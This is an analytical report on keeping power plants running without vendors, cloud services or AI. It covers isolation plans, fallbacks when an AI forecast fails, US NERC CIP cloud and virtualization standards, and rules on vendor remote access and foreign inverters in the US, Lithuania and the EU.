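There is little public evidence on cost. BlackBerry's *What CI Fortify Asks Utilities to Spend* argues that small utilities overestimate the capital cost because they imagine having to build a parallel system. BlackBerry sells security and communications software, so it has a reason to call the work affordable. Its argument is plausible for the cheapest measures, such as local accounts, paper plans and offline copies of files, but less convincing for a utility that has already retired its on-site SCADA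 system and would have to buy another.

### Plans for isolation

A fallback is most useful if staff know when to disconnect and in what order. The NCSC makes this the last of the eight principles in its January 2026 guidance on connecting control systems. It says operators should design critical systems to work independently of outside services, regularly test their isolation plan, and link it to the company's business continuity plan. The agency also asks for a clear, tested procedure for working manually under an earlier principle. It describes the principles as goals rather than minimum requirements.

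How selectively an operator can disconnect depends on how it set up its network beforehand. If every device on a site shares one open network, the operator has little choice but to cut all external connections, according to the NCSC. If the connections are well separated, staff can block one compromised supplier and keep the others connected. A site with a data diode can cut all its other connections and still send readings out. Staff may then need to check that the incoming values are within the expected range.

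A company with many sites also needs a plan for isolating all of them, since an attacker may spread through something they share. The NCSC allows exceptions to isolation for data flows whose loss would endanger people or cause harm on a national scale, but it wants technical controls such as data diodes to protect those flows.

The Australian Signals Directorate sets a stricter goal in its July 2026 advice. An operator can disconnect gradually as a threat grows, but it must be capable of complete isolation in the end. ("Must" here means good practice, not law.) The example is a fictional electricity transmission company that works through five steps:

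1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop staff on the premises from reaching them remotely.
3. Cut every connection between the control systems and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what would trigger each step, so a night-shift manager doesn't have to weigh lost revenue against a vague warning.

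At the 200 MW plant, the third of these defensive steps would cut off the plant's own control centre, because its dispatchers work through a SCADA system in a commercial cloud. The operator therefore has to be able to run the plant locally before it can safely take that step. A company with its SCADA system on site could take the same step and lose only office reports and vendor support.

The directorate accepts that full physical isolation may not be feasible where core operations depend on internet-facing services or widely spread sites. Those operators should strengthen the boundary around the systems that stay connected and be ready to rebuild them quickly. The exception is sensible for a company with hundreds of small substations. But a company that chose cloud hosting last year, and could still add a local fallback, might also use it as an excuse not to.

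Isolated systems miss security updates, outside specialists can see less of them, and staff carry files in on USB sticks that may be infected. Someone also has to check that the isolation works, for example by regularly testing whether a computer on the office network can reach the control network. The directorate tells operators to keep a secure paper copy of the plan. This is wise because they may not be able to reach the electronic copy once systems are disconnected.

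This work is partly a response to attackers' growing abilities. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* mentions advanced AI among the technologies making malicious actors more capable. Attackers' use of AI could therefore force an operator to disconnect and lose the AI it uses.

### Switching the AI off

Disconnecting the internet doesn't test whether an operator can run without a model hosted at the plant, so the operator has to switch the model off separately. It should stay off for at least a full day, preferably one with many alarms, because an assistant that summarises alarms is easy to manage without when there are few.

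In their joint AI guidance of December 2025, CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds, such as a minimum level of performance or safety, for reverting to traditional automation or manual operation. They also advise operators to include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident procedures. The AI should fail gracefully, without disrupting critical operations.

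CISA leaves the choice of thresholds to the operator. The example plant might stop using the vendor's forecast for its battery and return to a fixed timetable after two consecutive days with errors above 20 MWh. This rule would not have helped on the Tuesday when the new model was wrong by 30 MWh, because it requires a second bad day, but it would have stopped the error from continuing all week. A performance threshold usually detects a bad model only after some bad predictions, so it can't replace a fixed limit in the plant controller.

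CISA warns that problems with AI that acts directly can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors as points where a person steps in. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. An emergency shutdown that runs on fixed logic, on hardware the AI can't alter, satisfies this advice without anyone having to judge how good the model is.

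Keeping the option to revert is tedious because someone has to update the old timetable as the plant adds batteries and the grid operator changes its rules. If the timetable was written when the plant had half as many batteries, switching to it may be worse than using a mediocre forecast for another day. The operator can avoid this by running the old method alongside the AI, without letting the old method send commands, and comparing the two every week.

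Staff also need practice. CISA suggests teaching them to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or what they can see and hear. Christopher reports that organisations which felt fully prepared for future threats were more likely to include field technicians in their exercises, but the survey report gives the difference as 66% in one place and seven times in another. Either figure shows only a correlation, and respondents rated their own preparedness. Including technicians still makes sense because they would be the ones driving to the substation.

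### Do operators rehearse?

Many operators have recovery plans, but fewer test them. In the SANS survey, 66% of respondents said their organisations had backup, recovery or failover procedures specific to OT, but only a third tested or simulated recovery, and 31% had site-level plans for cyber incidents. About a third (32%) said they tested their resilience plans annually, 9% said they did so only after an incident or near miss, and 16% said they never formally tested them.

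These figures probably make the industry look better prepared than it is. People who answer a long security survey are likely to work for organisations that take security seriously, and Christopher counts tabletop discussions as well as hands-on tests. Managers can talk through the loss of a cloud service without discovering that the local screen needs that service to check passwords. Only a fifth of respondents worked in energy.

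The survey also didn't ask whether anyone had kept a plant running with the vendor's cloud disconnected or AI features switched off. It did ask about monitoring of cloud systems, and 17% of respondents said they used no cloud. The other 83% don't necessarily all use cloud-based control, because the question also covered office systems. Many of the organisations that test recovery may have simulated a ransomware attack on their own servers and assumed that their suppliers would remain available.

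Grid control centres rehearse more regularly because NERC requires a yearly backup test, which doesn't cover plants like the example. The drills may not be very demanding. *Adding Realism to Back-up Control Center Drills*, from MRO, a regional body that oversees grid reliability, suggests adding a discussion of a real emergency to the usual drill.

Industry-wide exercises tend to focus on communication. The US Department of Energy's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026) invited electricity companies to test their emergency communications during September. New Zealand holds an annual simulation in which companies practise their processes and communications for a major power system event, according to the Electricity Authority's *Industry Exercise 2025 report*. These exercises are useful because an operator who can't reach the grid operator by phone will struggle with any fallback, but a company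 could do well in both without disconnecting a vendor.

Audits might fill the gap if they were public. FERC (2025) has audited companies against the CIP standards every year since fiscal 2016. Its staff publish only general lessons from the audits, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. The law firm reports that most of the companies' security processes met the requirements in 2025, but that doesn't show the companies could run a plant for a month without its vendors.

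Official guidance for water utilities focuses on what they should start doing. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* encourages utilities to test a graduated isolation plan periodically. In July 2026, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency stressed maintaining and testing manual operation, according to Eagle Hill Consulting, which sells advice to utilities. Neither source gives a figure for how many utilities do this. Crews in Plymouth, Minnesota, ran their equipment by hand that same month, which is better evidence than either source but comes from only one city.

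Better evidence may come from CISA, which has begun assessing whether individual operators can work in isolation. When Cybersecurity Dive reported on this in May 2026, the agency had started only a couple of assessments, as a pilot. Its regional offices, which will do much of the work, had lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations, though CISA had permission to hire 329 people for critical vacancies across the agency. Other operators would learn more from even a short anonymous summary of how long each plant kept running, and which missing service stopped it, than from another survey of plans.

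## What do US grid rules allow on virtual machines and in the cloud?

The Australian, British and CISA advice on isolation is voluntary, but companies that run the North American high-voltage grid must also follow NERC's cyber security (CIP) standards, which NERC and FERC can enforce. The current CIP standards don't mention the cloud, but they keep most large control systems out of it because NERC wrote them for physical equipment that an operator owns and can identify.

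### Devices inside a perimeter

Under NERC's CIP standards, an operator begins by listing what it has to protect. In *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, Tom Alrich explains how the list works. He has blogged about the standards since 2013 and attended many of the meetings where NERC's volunteers drafted them. The basic unit is the "Cyber Asset", which NERC defines as a programmable electronic device. A device belongs on the list of control equipment if its loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. Software comes under the standards only if it runs on a listed device.

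A cloud customer can't draw up that list, because the provider may move a virtual machine from one physical server to another without telling anyone. With "serverless" services, the customer has no virtual machine of its own, and the provider runs each piece of code on whatever computer is free. Folkerth, the ReliabilityFirst consultant who is helping to draft NERC's cloud rules, concludes that nobody can apply device-based standards to cloud services. The standards also rely heavily on a network perimeter, a boundary around the listed devices with a few guarded entrances. That suits a control room better than a cloud, where access depends mostly on who has logged in.

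An auditor might ask a grid operator for the update history of the server behind the dispatchers' screens and the names of everyone who can enter the room where it is kept. An operator with its own server can produce both. An operator that uses the cloud would need the provider to supply these records for every machine that hosted the system during the audit period, and a provider with many thousands of customers has little reason to compile them for one.

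In a post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, Alrich counted 110 requirements, or parts of requirements, that apply to a control system in the cloud, such as outsourced SCADA. He counted 95 for systems that control or monitor electronic access, including cloud-based security monitoring. He writes that the standards don't prohibit running either kind of system in the cloud, but that doing so while complying is "effectively impossible" for high- and medium-impact systems. Security vendors are moving their products to the cloud, so a utility may have to turn down the better version of a tool to pass an audit.

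Information about control systems is easier to move to the cloud. Revised standards that took effect on 1 January 2024 let operators protect it by methods such as encryption, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026). An encrypted file stays protected whichever server holds it, so the operator no longer has to account for the server. Only ten requirements or parts of requirements apply to cloud software that uses such information, Alrich wrote in another post on Energy Central. But he found that companies were using few of these services 18 months after the standards took effect, probably because they were unsure how to comply. Control systems may also be slow to move to the cloud, even if the rules allow it.

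### The 1,500 MW threshold

The CIP standards are much less demanding for low-impact systems, which are those below the medium-impact class. FERC describes the medium-impact class as smaller control centres, ultra-high-voltage transmission, and large substations and generating facilities. A control centre that operates generators becomes medium-impact once the generators total 1,500 MW. Below that threshold, a company can run it in a cloud without producing most of the evidence described above.

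Some small companies did just that, and Folkerth warns that they are now outgrowing the exemption. A company that operates seven 200 MW plants from a cloud has 1,400 MW and a low-impact control centre. An eighth plant brings it to 1,600 MW. Its software and dispatchers are the same, but it now has to meet medium-impact requirements, which is almost impossible in a cloud. It can build a control centre on its own premises, decline the eighth plant, or carry on and risk being found in violation. It might also be tempted to split the fleet between two control centres of 800 MW each. If both ran in the same cloud account, the split would lower the rating without making the grid safer.

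The most serious gap in the rating system is that the threshold applies to each operator separately. Twenty companies with 1,000 MW each would all have low-impact control centres, even if they all used the same cloud region and a single outage could leave 20,000 MW without a dispatcher.

Operators that count only their large plants may control more than 1,500 MW without realising it. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, one lesson from FERC staff's CIP audits in fiscal 2025 was that companies should consider distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels and small batteries, when they rate their control centres.

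In the other two lessons in the law firm's summary, staff want companies to check the compliance work that third parties do for them and to evaluate the compliance risk of using cloud services. So the auditors regard cloud services as a current compliance problem, but the lessons don't include how many companies use them or what went wrong. They also address the risk of breaking the rules, not the risk of losing control of a power plant.

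### What Order No. 919 changes

On 19 March 2026 FERC approved 11 CIP standards revised to cover virtual machines in Order No. 919, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). Many companies would like to run several virtual machines on one physical server in their own building, but the current standards assume that each computer is a separate physical machine. In July 2024 NERC asked FERC to approve the changes so that operators could adopt virtualization fully, though they are not required to do so.

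NERC added four terms to its glossary. A Virtual Cyber Asset is, roughly, a virtual machine. Shared Cyber Infrastructure is the physical equipment that several virtual machines use, and a Management Interface is used to configure that equipment. Cyber System covers both physical and virtual computers. NERC also revised 18 existing definitions, including the one for the security perimeter, so that operators can use other ways to keep intruders out.

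The management interface needs particular care because anyone who controls it may be able to delete the main SCADA server and its backup in the same minute, since both are entries in the same list. The Edison Electric Institute (EEI), a trade association of US electricity companies, told FERC that virtualization makes systems more resilient by reducing their dependence on hardware. This is true when a server's power supply burns out and its virtual machines restart on another server, but less so when the fault is in the shared storage or the management software, or when an engineer has put both copies on one physical machine. FERC accepted the general case for virtualization without citing any failure rates.

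The revised standards also give operators more ways to control changes. Operators now compare each device with a baseline, a fixed record of what it should contain. A virtual machine may exist for only an hour, or may not belong to any particular server, so its baseline can be out of date before anyone checks it. Neither the old approach nor the new one would have caught the overnight update at the example plant, because it changed nothing on site.

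FERC has now permitted virtualization on an operator's own hardware, but its order does not address hosting virtual machines in a rented cloud. GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud hosting explicitly, and FERC replied in a footnote that the matter was outside the scope of the proceeding. An operator using its own hardware can still list the servers, lock the room and decide who gets a key, whereas in a cloud the provider does those things. An operator of a medium-impact control centre in a rented cloud therefore has the same trouble producing evidence as before.

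### Exceptions for equipment that can't comply

Some equipment can't do what the CIP standards require. Companies gave FERC examples such as satellite clocks and the panels that control locked doors. For such equipment, an operator currently applies for a "technical feasibility exception". It has to justify the request, propose another form of protection and explain how it will eventually stop needing the exception. FERC set up this process in 2008 so that companies wouldn't have to scrap long-lived equipment early.

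NERC proposed to replace the exception process with the phrase "per system capability" in nine requirements, and to add the phrase to six others that never had an exception. An operator would decide for itself that a system couldn't perform a required action, record why, and show that reasoning to an auditor if asked. NERC's example is a "black box" device whose firmware offers few settings.

FERC agreed that the old process was too slow. Operators had to seek approval again each time they added a similar device, which could delay security improvements. But the commissioners objected that under NERC's version nobody would know how many exceptions operators were taking, apart from those found in audits. They also noted that the duty to protect the equipment in some other way appeared only in NERC's petition and comments, not in the standards.

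NERC and MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, expected little change in how often operators would use the exception. EEI expected more exceptions, because protective relays and similar equipment lack security features that future standards may require. EEI's forecast is probably more accurate, since six more requirements now allow exceptions and operators don't have to ask before using one.

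FERC approved the new wording without bringing back prior approval, but attached three conditions. NERC must set clear criteria for using the exception, including what operators have to document and their obligation to find another protection. Operators must report each exception to NERC or its regional body, stating the requirement concerned, the reason and the substitute measure. NERC must also send FERC an annual report with anonymous totals, the kinds of equipment involved and the kinds of protection that operators used instead.

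These reports could become a rough public measure of how much grid equipment owners can't fully secure. Some devices with built-in AI may be counted if their owners can't change the settings. But FERC didn't ask NERC to record whether a device contains AI or needs its vendor's cloud, so a closed vendor system and a twenty-year-old clock could be counted the same way.

The exception doesn't solve the cloud problem, because an operator has to show that a system is incapable of something the rules require. A cloud provider's servers can take updates and keep logs, but the customer can't prove that they have done so.

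Operators have to comply with all 11 standards from 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's September letter. Under NERC's timetable, the standards become mandatory on the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after FERC's order takes effect. The order took effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, so in mid-May 2026 at the earliest. Twenty-four months later is mid-May 2028, and the next quarter starts on 1 July. Some law firms give April 2028 instead, which is the result of counting from 19 March, the day FERC issued the order.

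A company that notifies its regional body can also switch early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order takes effect. The first of these dates falls no earlier than mid-November 2026, and FERC wants the criteria for exceptions to be ready by then. NERC has scheduled a public session on early adoption and exception reporting for 7 December, so the first companies to switch may have to commit before it takes place.

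### A separate set of standards for the cloud

NERC is dealing with cloud hosting in another project, *Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*. NERC (2024) authorised the project to write requirements that "enable but not require" cloud services. It also wants auditors to be able to check these services.

The drafting team's first approach, from January to August 2025, was to amend the existing standards and add one on cloud services, CIP-016. Folkerth reports that the existing standards would have needed too many changes and that CIP-016 would have been huge. Meeting notes from June 2025, published by NERC (2025), record another difficulty. The team was trying to write duties for cloud providers, but utilities would be responsible for meeting them, so a power company would have broken the rule if Amazon failed to report an incident.

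In August 2025 the team gave up amending the existing standards and began a parallel set, the 100-series, in which CIP-102 corresponds to CIP-002, CIP-103 to CIP-003, and so on. The existing standards remain almost unchanged. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes the result as a more flexible model that could fundamentally change how companies organise compliance.

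The new standards would set objectives where many existing ones prescribe controls. In an invented example, a prescriptive rule might require an operator to log every connection through a listed firewall, while an objective might be that only authorised people can send commands to a generator. The operator would write a system security plan explaining how it will meet the objective, and an auditor would check whether it followed the plan. The plan would also record which duties belong to the utility and which to the cloud provider, according to HSI's *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026), a blog post from a compliance vendor. This would partly resolve the difficulty from June 2025, because the utility would remain responsible but could show an auditor what it arranged with the provider.

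Operators could keep the existing standards for any system with no cloud component, but would have to use the 100-series for any system they moved to a cloud. They could also use the 100-series for all their systems, on their own premises and in the cloud, to avoid running two compliance programmes.

If these standards were in force, the company with eight plants could keep its cloud control centre, provided its security plan satisfied the auditors. Folkerth's summary contains no exemption for low-impact systems, so a company with only seven plants might have to write a plan too. That would improve on the present threshold, which leaves small cloud-based control centres with light duties no matter how many of them share a provider.

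The team published a white paper on the idea in December 2025 and received 45 responses representing about 85 companies. Folkerth reports overwhelming agreement, though he is on the team and is describing the reception of his own work. Many respondents worried about keeping two sets of standards indefinitely and wanted a plan for retiring the old one. Some asked for field trials before final approval, and for guidance on the security plans. The trials are a good idea because auditors who read a fixed rule in much the same way can still disagree about whether a plan is good enough.

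### The September ballot

In March 2026 the team was aiming for a first industry ballot in September. According to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), the team posted drafts of four standards (CIP-102, CIP-103, CIP-105 and CIP-113) on 8 July. Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, listed the posting as an informal comment period ending on 21 August. There is no public sign that the September ballot took place.

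Alrich writes that the team has admitted voting won't start until early 2027, and perhaps not even then. He is the only source for this, but it is consistent with NERC's plans. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), dated 5 August, schedules drafting to finish by December 2026 and gives no ballot date. NERC expects the cloud project to take 7,080 hours of experts' time, about a third of the total for the nine projects it wants to finish before it changes its procedures in late 2027.

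A first ballot rarely settles anything. In 2026 so far, 82% of initial ballots have failed, along with 64% of second ballots and 59% of third ones. If the cloud standards faced the same odds each time, they would have about a 31% chance of still failing after three rounds:

0.82 × 0.64 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31.

That is only a rough guide, because the rates come from other projects and this one involves about a dozen standards, which don't all have to pass or fail together. After the industry vote, NERC's board and FERC must also approve the standards. Alrich thinks they are unlikely to be in use before 2030.

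In November 2025, Alrich wrote in *What I am proposing for cloud “regulation”* that the project team was "unlikely ever to finish" the tasks it had taken on. In a later post, he called timing only his second biggest concern, and worried more that the team would hurry so much that the standards "won't do much good" once in place. Both criticisms could be true if the team has set itself too much work and then a tight deadline.

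His most useful objection is that the draft leaves key terms undefined. To replace the listed device in the 100-series, the team drafted the term "BES Cyber Services and Systems". (BES stands for bulk electric system, the high-voltage grid.) The team kept the 15-minute test but replaced the device with "one or more cyber services or systems", without defining either a service or a system. A cloud product may consist of hundreds of small programs that its maker calls microservices. One auditor could treat the whole product as a single system, and another could want each microservice on the list.

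A similar problem arose with the current standards, which companies began preparing for in 2014, because NERC never defined "programmable" in them. Companies and their auditors argued about the word for years and ended up with an unwritten understanding that any auditor could abandon. Alrich estimates that correcting a definition after approval takes two or three years, so he wants the team to correct the definition before the ballot.

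The team has reasons for writing broadly. Folkerth argues that security and other software is moving to the cloud whether or not NERC is ready, and that the standards should allow for technologies nobody has yet. A narrow definition of "service" could become as outdated as "device" has. Alrich agrees that the team had to stop using the device as its starting point and was right to keep the 15-minute test. A short definition with a few worked examples would answer most of his objection without tying the standards to today's products.

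### Is there a duty to keep a fallback?

Among US grid rules, EOP-008 comes closest to requiring an independent fallback, because it bars primary and backup control functions from depending on each other. On a plain reading, two control rooms using one application in one cloud region would break that rule, but two using separate clouds might not, even if both needed the internet. The standard does not require the backup to be free of machine learning. It also does not cover companies that only operate generators, including those with control centres in the cloud.

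CIP-009 covers recovery plans for restoring a control system after it fails. An operator can have a good plan for rebuilding its SCADA system from a copy held by its cloud provider and still have no fallback for running its plants while the provider is down. FERC approved a revised CIP-009 among the 11 standards, but its reasons for doing so don't address operating without a cloud. FERC's discussion of the standards doesn't mention AI.

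The 15-minute test probably leaves out some of the AI that matters most. At the example plant, a bad forecast at 07:00 led the battery to sell too much energy, and the battery ran out at 19:24, more than 12 hours later. The plant is too small for a medium rating, but the same thing could happen across a large fleet. Alrich reads the test as implying a direct connection to a sensor or actuator. On his reading, the vendor's forecasting service would not count as a control system under the existing or draft standards, even though its forecast determined how much energy the battery had left for the evening.

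An AI agent that sent set points directly to the inverters would count. The operator of a medium-impact system would then have to secure the agent like any other control software, by restricting access to it and managing changes to it. The operator would not have to show that the plant could run with the agent switched off.

In a survey that Texas RE (2026) presented in July, industry respondents ranked attacks on AI tools eighteenth among at least 21 risks to grid security, below the compromise of cloud environments (eighth) and poor planning for incident response and recovery (fourteenth). The AI entry covered only deliberate attacks, so its rank doesn't show how much respondents worried about a model failing without an attacker. Even so, NERC names AI tools, cloud technologies and large computing loads as main subjects of its standards work for the next three years.

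The 100-series could still require operators to keep a fallback. That requirement would naturally belong in the series' counterpart to CIP-009, and the team did not include a draft of that standard in its July posting.

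## How do regulators limit vendors' remote access?

Since 1 April 2026, US grid rules have required the operator of the example plant to have a way to disconnect its vendors, though they don't require it to keep a fallback. Some other regulators limit who may connect to a plant, while others limit which equipment an owner can buy, or can buy with public money.

| What the rule does | Where | What it covers | Start |
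|---|---|---|---|
| Makes operators able to see and cut vendor sessions | US grid (CIP-005, CIP-003-9) | Control systems that vendors can reach | CIP-003-9: 1 April 2026 |
| Requires remote users to prove who they are | US grid (CIP-003-11) | Low-impact systems | 1 July 2029 |
| Bars suppliers from certain countries from remote control | Lithuania | Solar, wind and storage above 100 kW | 1 May 2025 for new plants, 1 June 2026 for existing ones |
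| Keeps new foreign models off the market | United States | Grid-connected inverters with a communication link | 28 July 2026 |
| Withholds public money | EU | Solar and battery inverters from high-risk countries | November 2026 on the grid, April 2027 off it |

### Seeing and cutting vendor sessions

For medium- and high-impact systems on the US grid, the main rule on remote access is NERC's CIP-005. Operators must have a way to see which vendor sessions are active and a way to disable them, whether a person or a program is connecting. People who log in remotely must also go through an intermediate computer and use multi-factor authentication. These requirements apply to a medium-impact system only if outside networks can reach it.

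Most grid control systems are low-impact, so CIP-005 doesn't apply to them. A new section of CIP-003-9 covers vendor access to these systems instead. According to *The Lighthouse*, Folkerth's column for ReliabilityFirst, an operator that lets vendors connect must be able to determine when they have access, disable that access, and detect known or suspected malicious communications in either direction. Folkerth takes disabling to mean both ending current sessions and preventing new ones.

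The standard lets the operator choose the method. The operator of the example plant could log connections at the site firewall and keep a rule ready to block the inverter manufacturer's servers. Operators must keep evidence for three years, but Folkerth warns that an audit of low-impact requirements can cover six, and that auditors may ask about any date in that period. The operator would therefore need dated records of who could connect, because a firewall printout made on the day of the audit would show only current access.

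NERC doesn't define "vendor" in the new section, and Folkerth advises companies to expect auditors to read the word broadly. He would treat anyone who isn't an employee as a vendor, unless that person goes through the same background checks and training as employees and uses a computer that the company manages. On this reading, a contractor that runs an owner's control room may be a vendor too. The owner would then need a way to cut off its own dispatchers, and might have nobody to replace them. (If the contractor is the company registered with NERC as the plant's operator, the duty falls on the contractor instead.)

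NERC's *CIP-003-11*, the version due in 2029, includes a note that operators need no inventory of their low-impact systems and no list of authorised users. This spares companies with hundreds of small sites a lot of paperwork. But it also means a company can comply without recording which connections belong to which vendor, information a dispatcher needs to cut off a single vendor.

Larger systems face stricter rules on who has access, and companies still break them. ReliabilityFirst's *Enforcement Explained* reports many violations over the past few years of another standard, CIP-004, which requires a process for removing people's physical and remote access. Companies use vendors for work such as network configuration, generator testing and cleaning. A utility may not hear for weeks that a vendor's engineer has left, though it would know if one of its own resigned.

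All these US duties fall on the operator, even if the weakness is in the vendor's own systems. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would also put duties on managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. It would let regulators designate other suppliers as critical too. This would help with a contractor that connects to fifty plants, because one regulator could check its security once instead of relying on fifty customers to do so.

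### Logins and monitoring at small sites

FERC approved the next set of rules for low-impact systems on 19 March 2026, the same day as the virtualization standards. *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) explains that FERC is concerned about a coordinated attack on many small sites, which could do much more harm than an attack on any one of them.

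CIP-003-11 requires operators to authenticate remote users and to protect passwords and other login information in transit. Operators will also have to check all traffic into or out of their low-impact systems, not just vendors' traffic, for malicious communications. They must still be able to disable vendor access, though ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse* notes that NERC has moved this requirement to a different section.

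Monitoring all traffic is an improvement, because intruders don't always come in through a vendor's connection. The attackers who stopped the Polish heating plant used a grid operator's private mobile network, so an operator that monitored only vendor traffic could have missed them.

A password alone may satisfy the login requirement, because FERC mentions multi-factor authentication only when it cites NERC's CIP Roadmap, which recommends measures for future standards and guidance. The attackers at the Polish wind and solar farms got in through gateways that required only a password.

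Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the standard was incomplete because it would require operators to detect intruders but not to respond to them. Haddad cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, and the 2021 attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline. He wanted FERC to send the standard back to NERC. Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and a requirement to divide networks so that an intruder at a small site couldn't move to a larger one.

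FERC conceded that the standard doesn't explicitly require a response unless a system is disrupted, but approved it unchanged. It replied that operators of low-impact systems must already have incident response plans and that the CIP Roadmap recommends better guidance on them. It encouraged NERC to cover response times in that guidance. This is only a partial answer, because guidance isn't binding. A company that leaves a Friday night warning unread until Monday might still comply with the standard.

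FERC had also asked whether NERC should study newer threats to small sites. NERC and the utilities' trade associations opposed a study, partly because NERC had already issued an alert on cross-border remote access and was using the responses to set its priorities. FERC agreed that another study would duplicate this work.

The expected costs are modest. FERC estimates that 1,673 companies will each spend 154 hours and $14,938 on paperwork over three years, or about $25 million in total. Only one of those hours is for documenting how to disable vendor access, presumably because companies already need a method under CIP-003-9. FERC adds about $19,000 in one-time costs for each of the 406 small companies, regardless of how many sites it has. For a small company with 20 plants, that is $950 per plant, which seems very little for equipment that monitors all of a plant's traffic.

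CIP-003-11 takes effect on 1 July 2029, according to the *Lighthouse* instalment on ReliabilityFirst's timetable for the three approved versions. Until then, operators of small sites have to check only their vendors' traffic for malicious communications. Folkerth advises them to monitor all traffic now, which would also avoid having to design the monitoring system twice.

### Lithuania's ban on remote control

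US grid rules let an operator give any vendor remote access, provided the operator can also cut off that access. Lithuania's parliament went further in November 2024 and passed a law that blocks Chinese manufacturers from remotely accessing solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kW. The law also covers control from any other country that Lithuania's national security strategy treats as a threat, and it isn't limited to inverters. Grid operators can now disconnect plants that don't comply, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026).

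The ban is on access, so an owner can in principle keep its Chinese inverters, but it must prove that it has closed the manufacturer's connection. According to Lrytas' *Įspėja saulės elektrinių savininkus* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, a certified cyber security specialist first audits the plant. The owner then takes any measures needed and sends the audit's conclusion and a signed declaration to ESO, which runs the distribution grid.

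Existing plants had until 31 May 2026 to comply. *Sertifikatų negavusių elektrinių savininkams liko kelios dienos* (Kapsevičius, 2026), in the business newspaper Verslo žinios, reported that ESO had declarations for almost 400 sites three days before the deadline and considered this number low. It is unclear how many sites had to file, so nobody outside ESO can calculate a compliance rate. Some owners may also have cut the connection without filing a declaration.

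No later count or disconnection is known. The energy regulator, VERT, which decides on penalties, promised "proportionate measures". It has good reason to be careful, because disconnecting hundreds of plants on 1 June would have taken generation off the grid, which the law is supposed to prevent. It would be more sensible to start with the largest plants and give the others a deadline. But if owners think that no plant will ever be disconnected, those who paid for an audit will feel foolish, and owners will take the next deadline less seriously.

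The 100 kW threshold also leaves a gap for small systems. ESO says the requirement mostly affects businesses, because private households usually have smaller systems. But a manufacturer could still control ten thousand 10 kW home systems through one portal, for a total of 100 MW, half the capacity of the example plant. Requiring the manufacturer to change the product, for example by giving the owner a switch that blocks remote commands, would be more practical than auditing each home.

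The Czech Republic has taken a milder approach. In September 2025 its cyber security agency, NÚKIB, issued a warning about products that send data to China or allow remote administration from there. Organisations under the country's cyber security law have to take the warning into account when they assess their risks, but it doesn't ban the products. A power company could therefore keep a Chinese supplier's connection if it justified the decision and protected itself in other ways.

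### Restrictions on new inverters

The US restricts foreign-made inverters through the Federal Communications Commission, or FCC (2026), which authorises equipment that communicates, as most modern inverters do. On 28 July it added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List of equipment that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. New models on the list can't get an authorisation, which can keep companies from importing or selling them. Models that the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale, and owners can keep the inverters they have, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters To The Covered List*.

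The agencies behind the decision argued that remote connections could let foreign firms switch off inverters or collect data, and could give attackers access. The restriction nevertheless depends on where a company makes the inverter, "regardless of the nationality of the producer". The list includes new models from German factories as well as Chinese ones. An inverter made in the United States is exempt if domestic parts make up more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. On this wording, a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio could avoid the restriction by buying enough American parts, even if the company's servers stayed in China.

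In August the FCC (2026) changed the definition at the request of the Department of War, the former Defense Department. The July version mentioned Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth and similar connections, which left it unclear whether inverters with only a network cable were covered. The new version includes wired connections and inverters that can take a communication module later. It exempts inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit and those not designed to operate in parallel with the grid. The department reasoned that a fault in, or attack on, an off-grid inverter has only local effects.

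A foreign manufacturer can still apply for a conditional approval from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security. The law firm Stoel Rives writes in *It Happened* that approval depends on a commitment to manufacture in the United States rather than on security, and that this route closes on 1 January 2028. If that is right, a company could win approval by promising to build a factory, even if it doesn't change who can send commands to its inverters. The rule would then do more for American manufacturing than for operators' control of their plants. The agencies acknowledge both aims, since they also named dependence on foreign supply as a risk.

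### Withholding EU money

The European Commission has instead set conditions on its funding. Under interim guidance from April 2026, clean energy projects that receive EU funding may not use solar inverters or the equivalent battery equipment from countries the Commission classes as high-risk. The rule starts in November for projects connected to the grid and next April for those that aren't, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). The Commission included off-grid equipment, which the US government left out as harmless to the grid. That decision makes more sense as economic policy than as grid protection, and a Commission spokesperson told S&P Global that the aim was to align funding with the EU's "economic security objectives".

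S&P Global's analysts estimate that Chinese suppliers provide more than 80% of Europe's solar inverters and over half of its storage inverters. They expect the ban to affect about 20% of projects, most of them large plants. An owner who builds without EU money can still buy a Chinese inverter and leave its connection open, and the guidance does not cover inverters already in service.

Cormac Gilligan, one of the analysts, expects inverters from European manufacturers to cost perhaps 10% to 20% more. He doesn't think this will add much to a project's total cost. If inverters made up 5% of that total, it would rise by 0.5% to 1%. Supply looks adequate too. Europe needs about 60 GW of inverters in 2026, and Gilligan estimates that its factories could supply more than 50 GW. He puts potential capacity in places such as the United States, the Middle East and India at another 100 GW.

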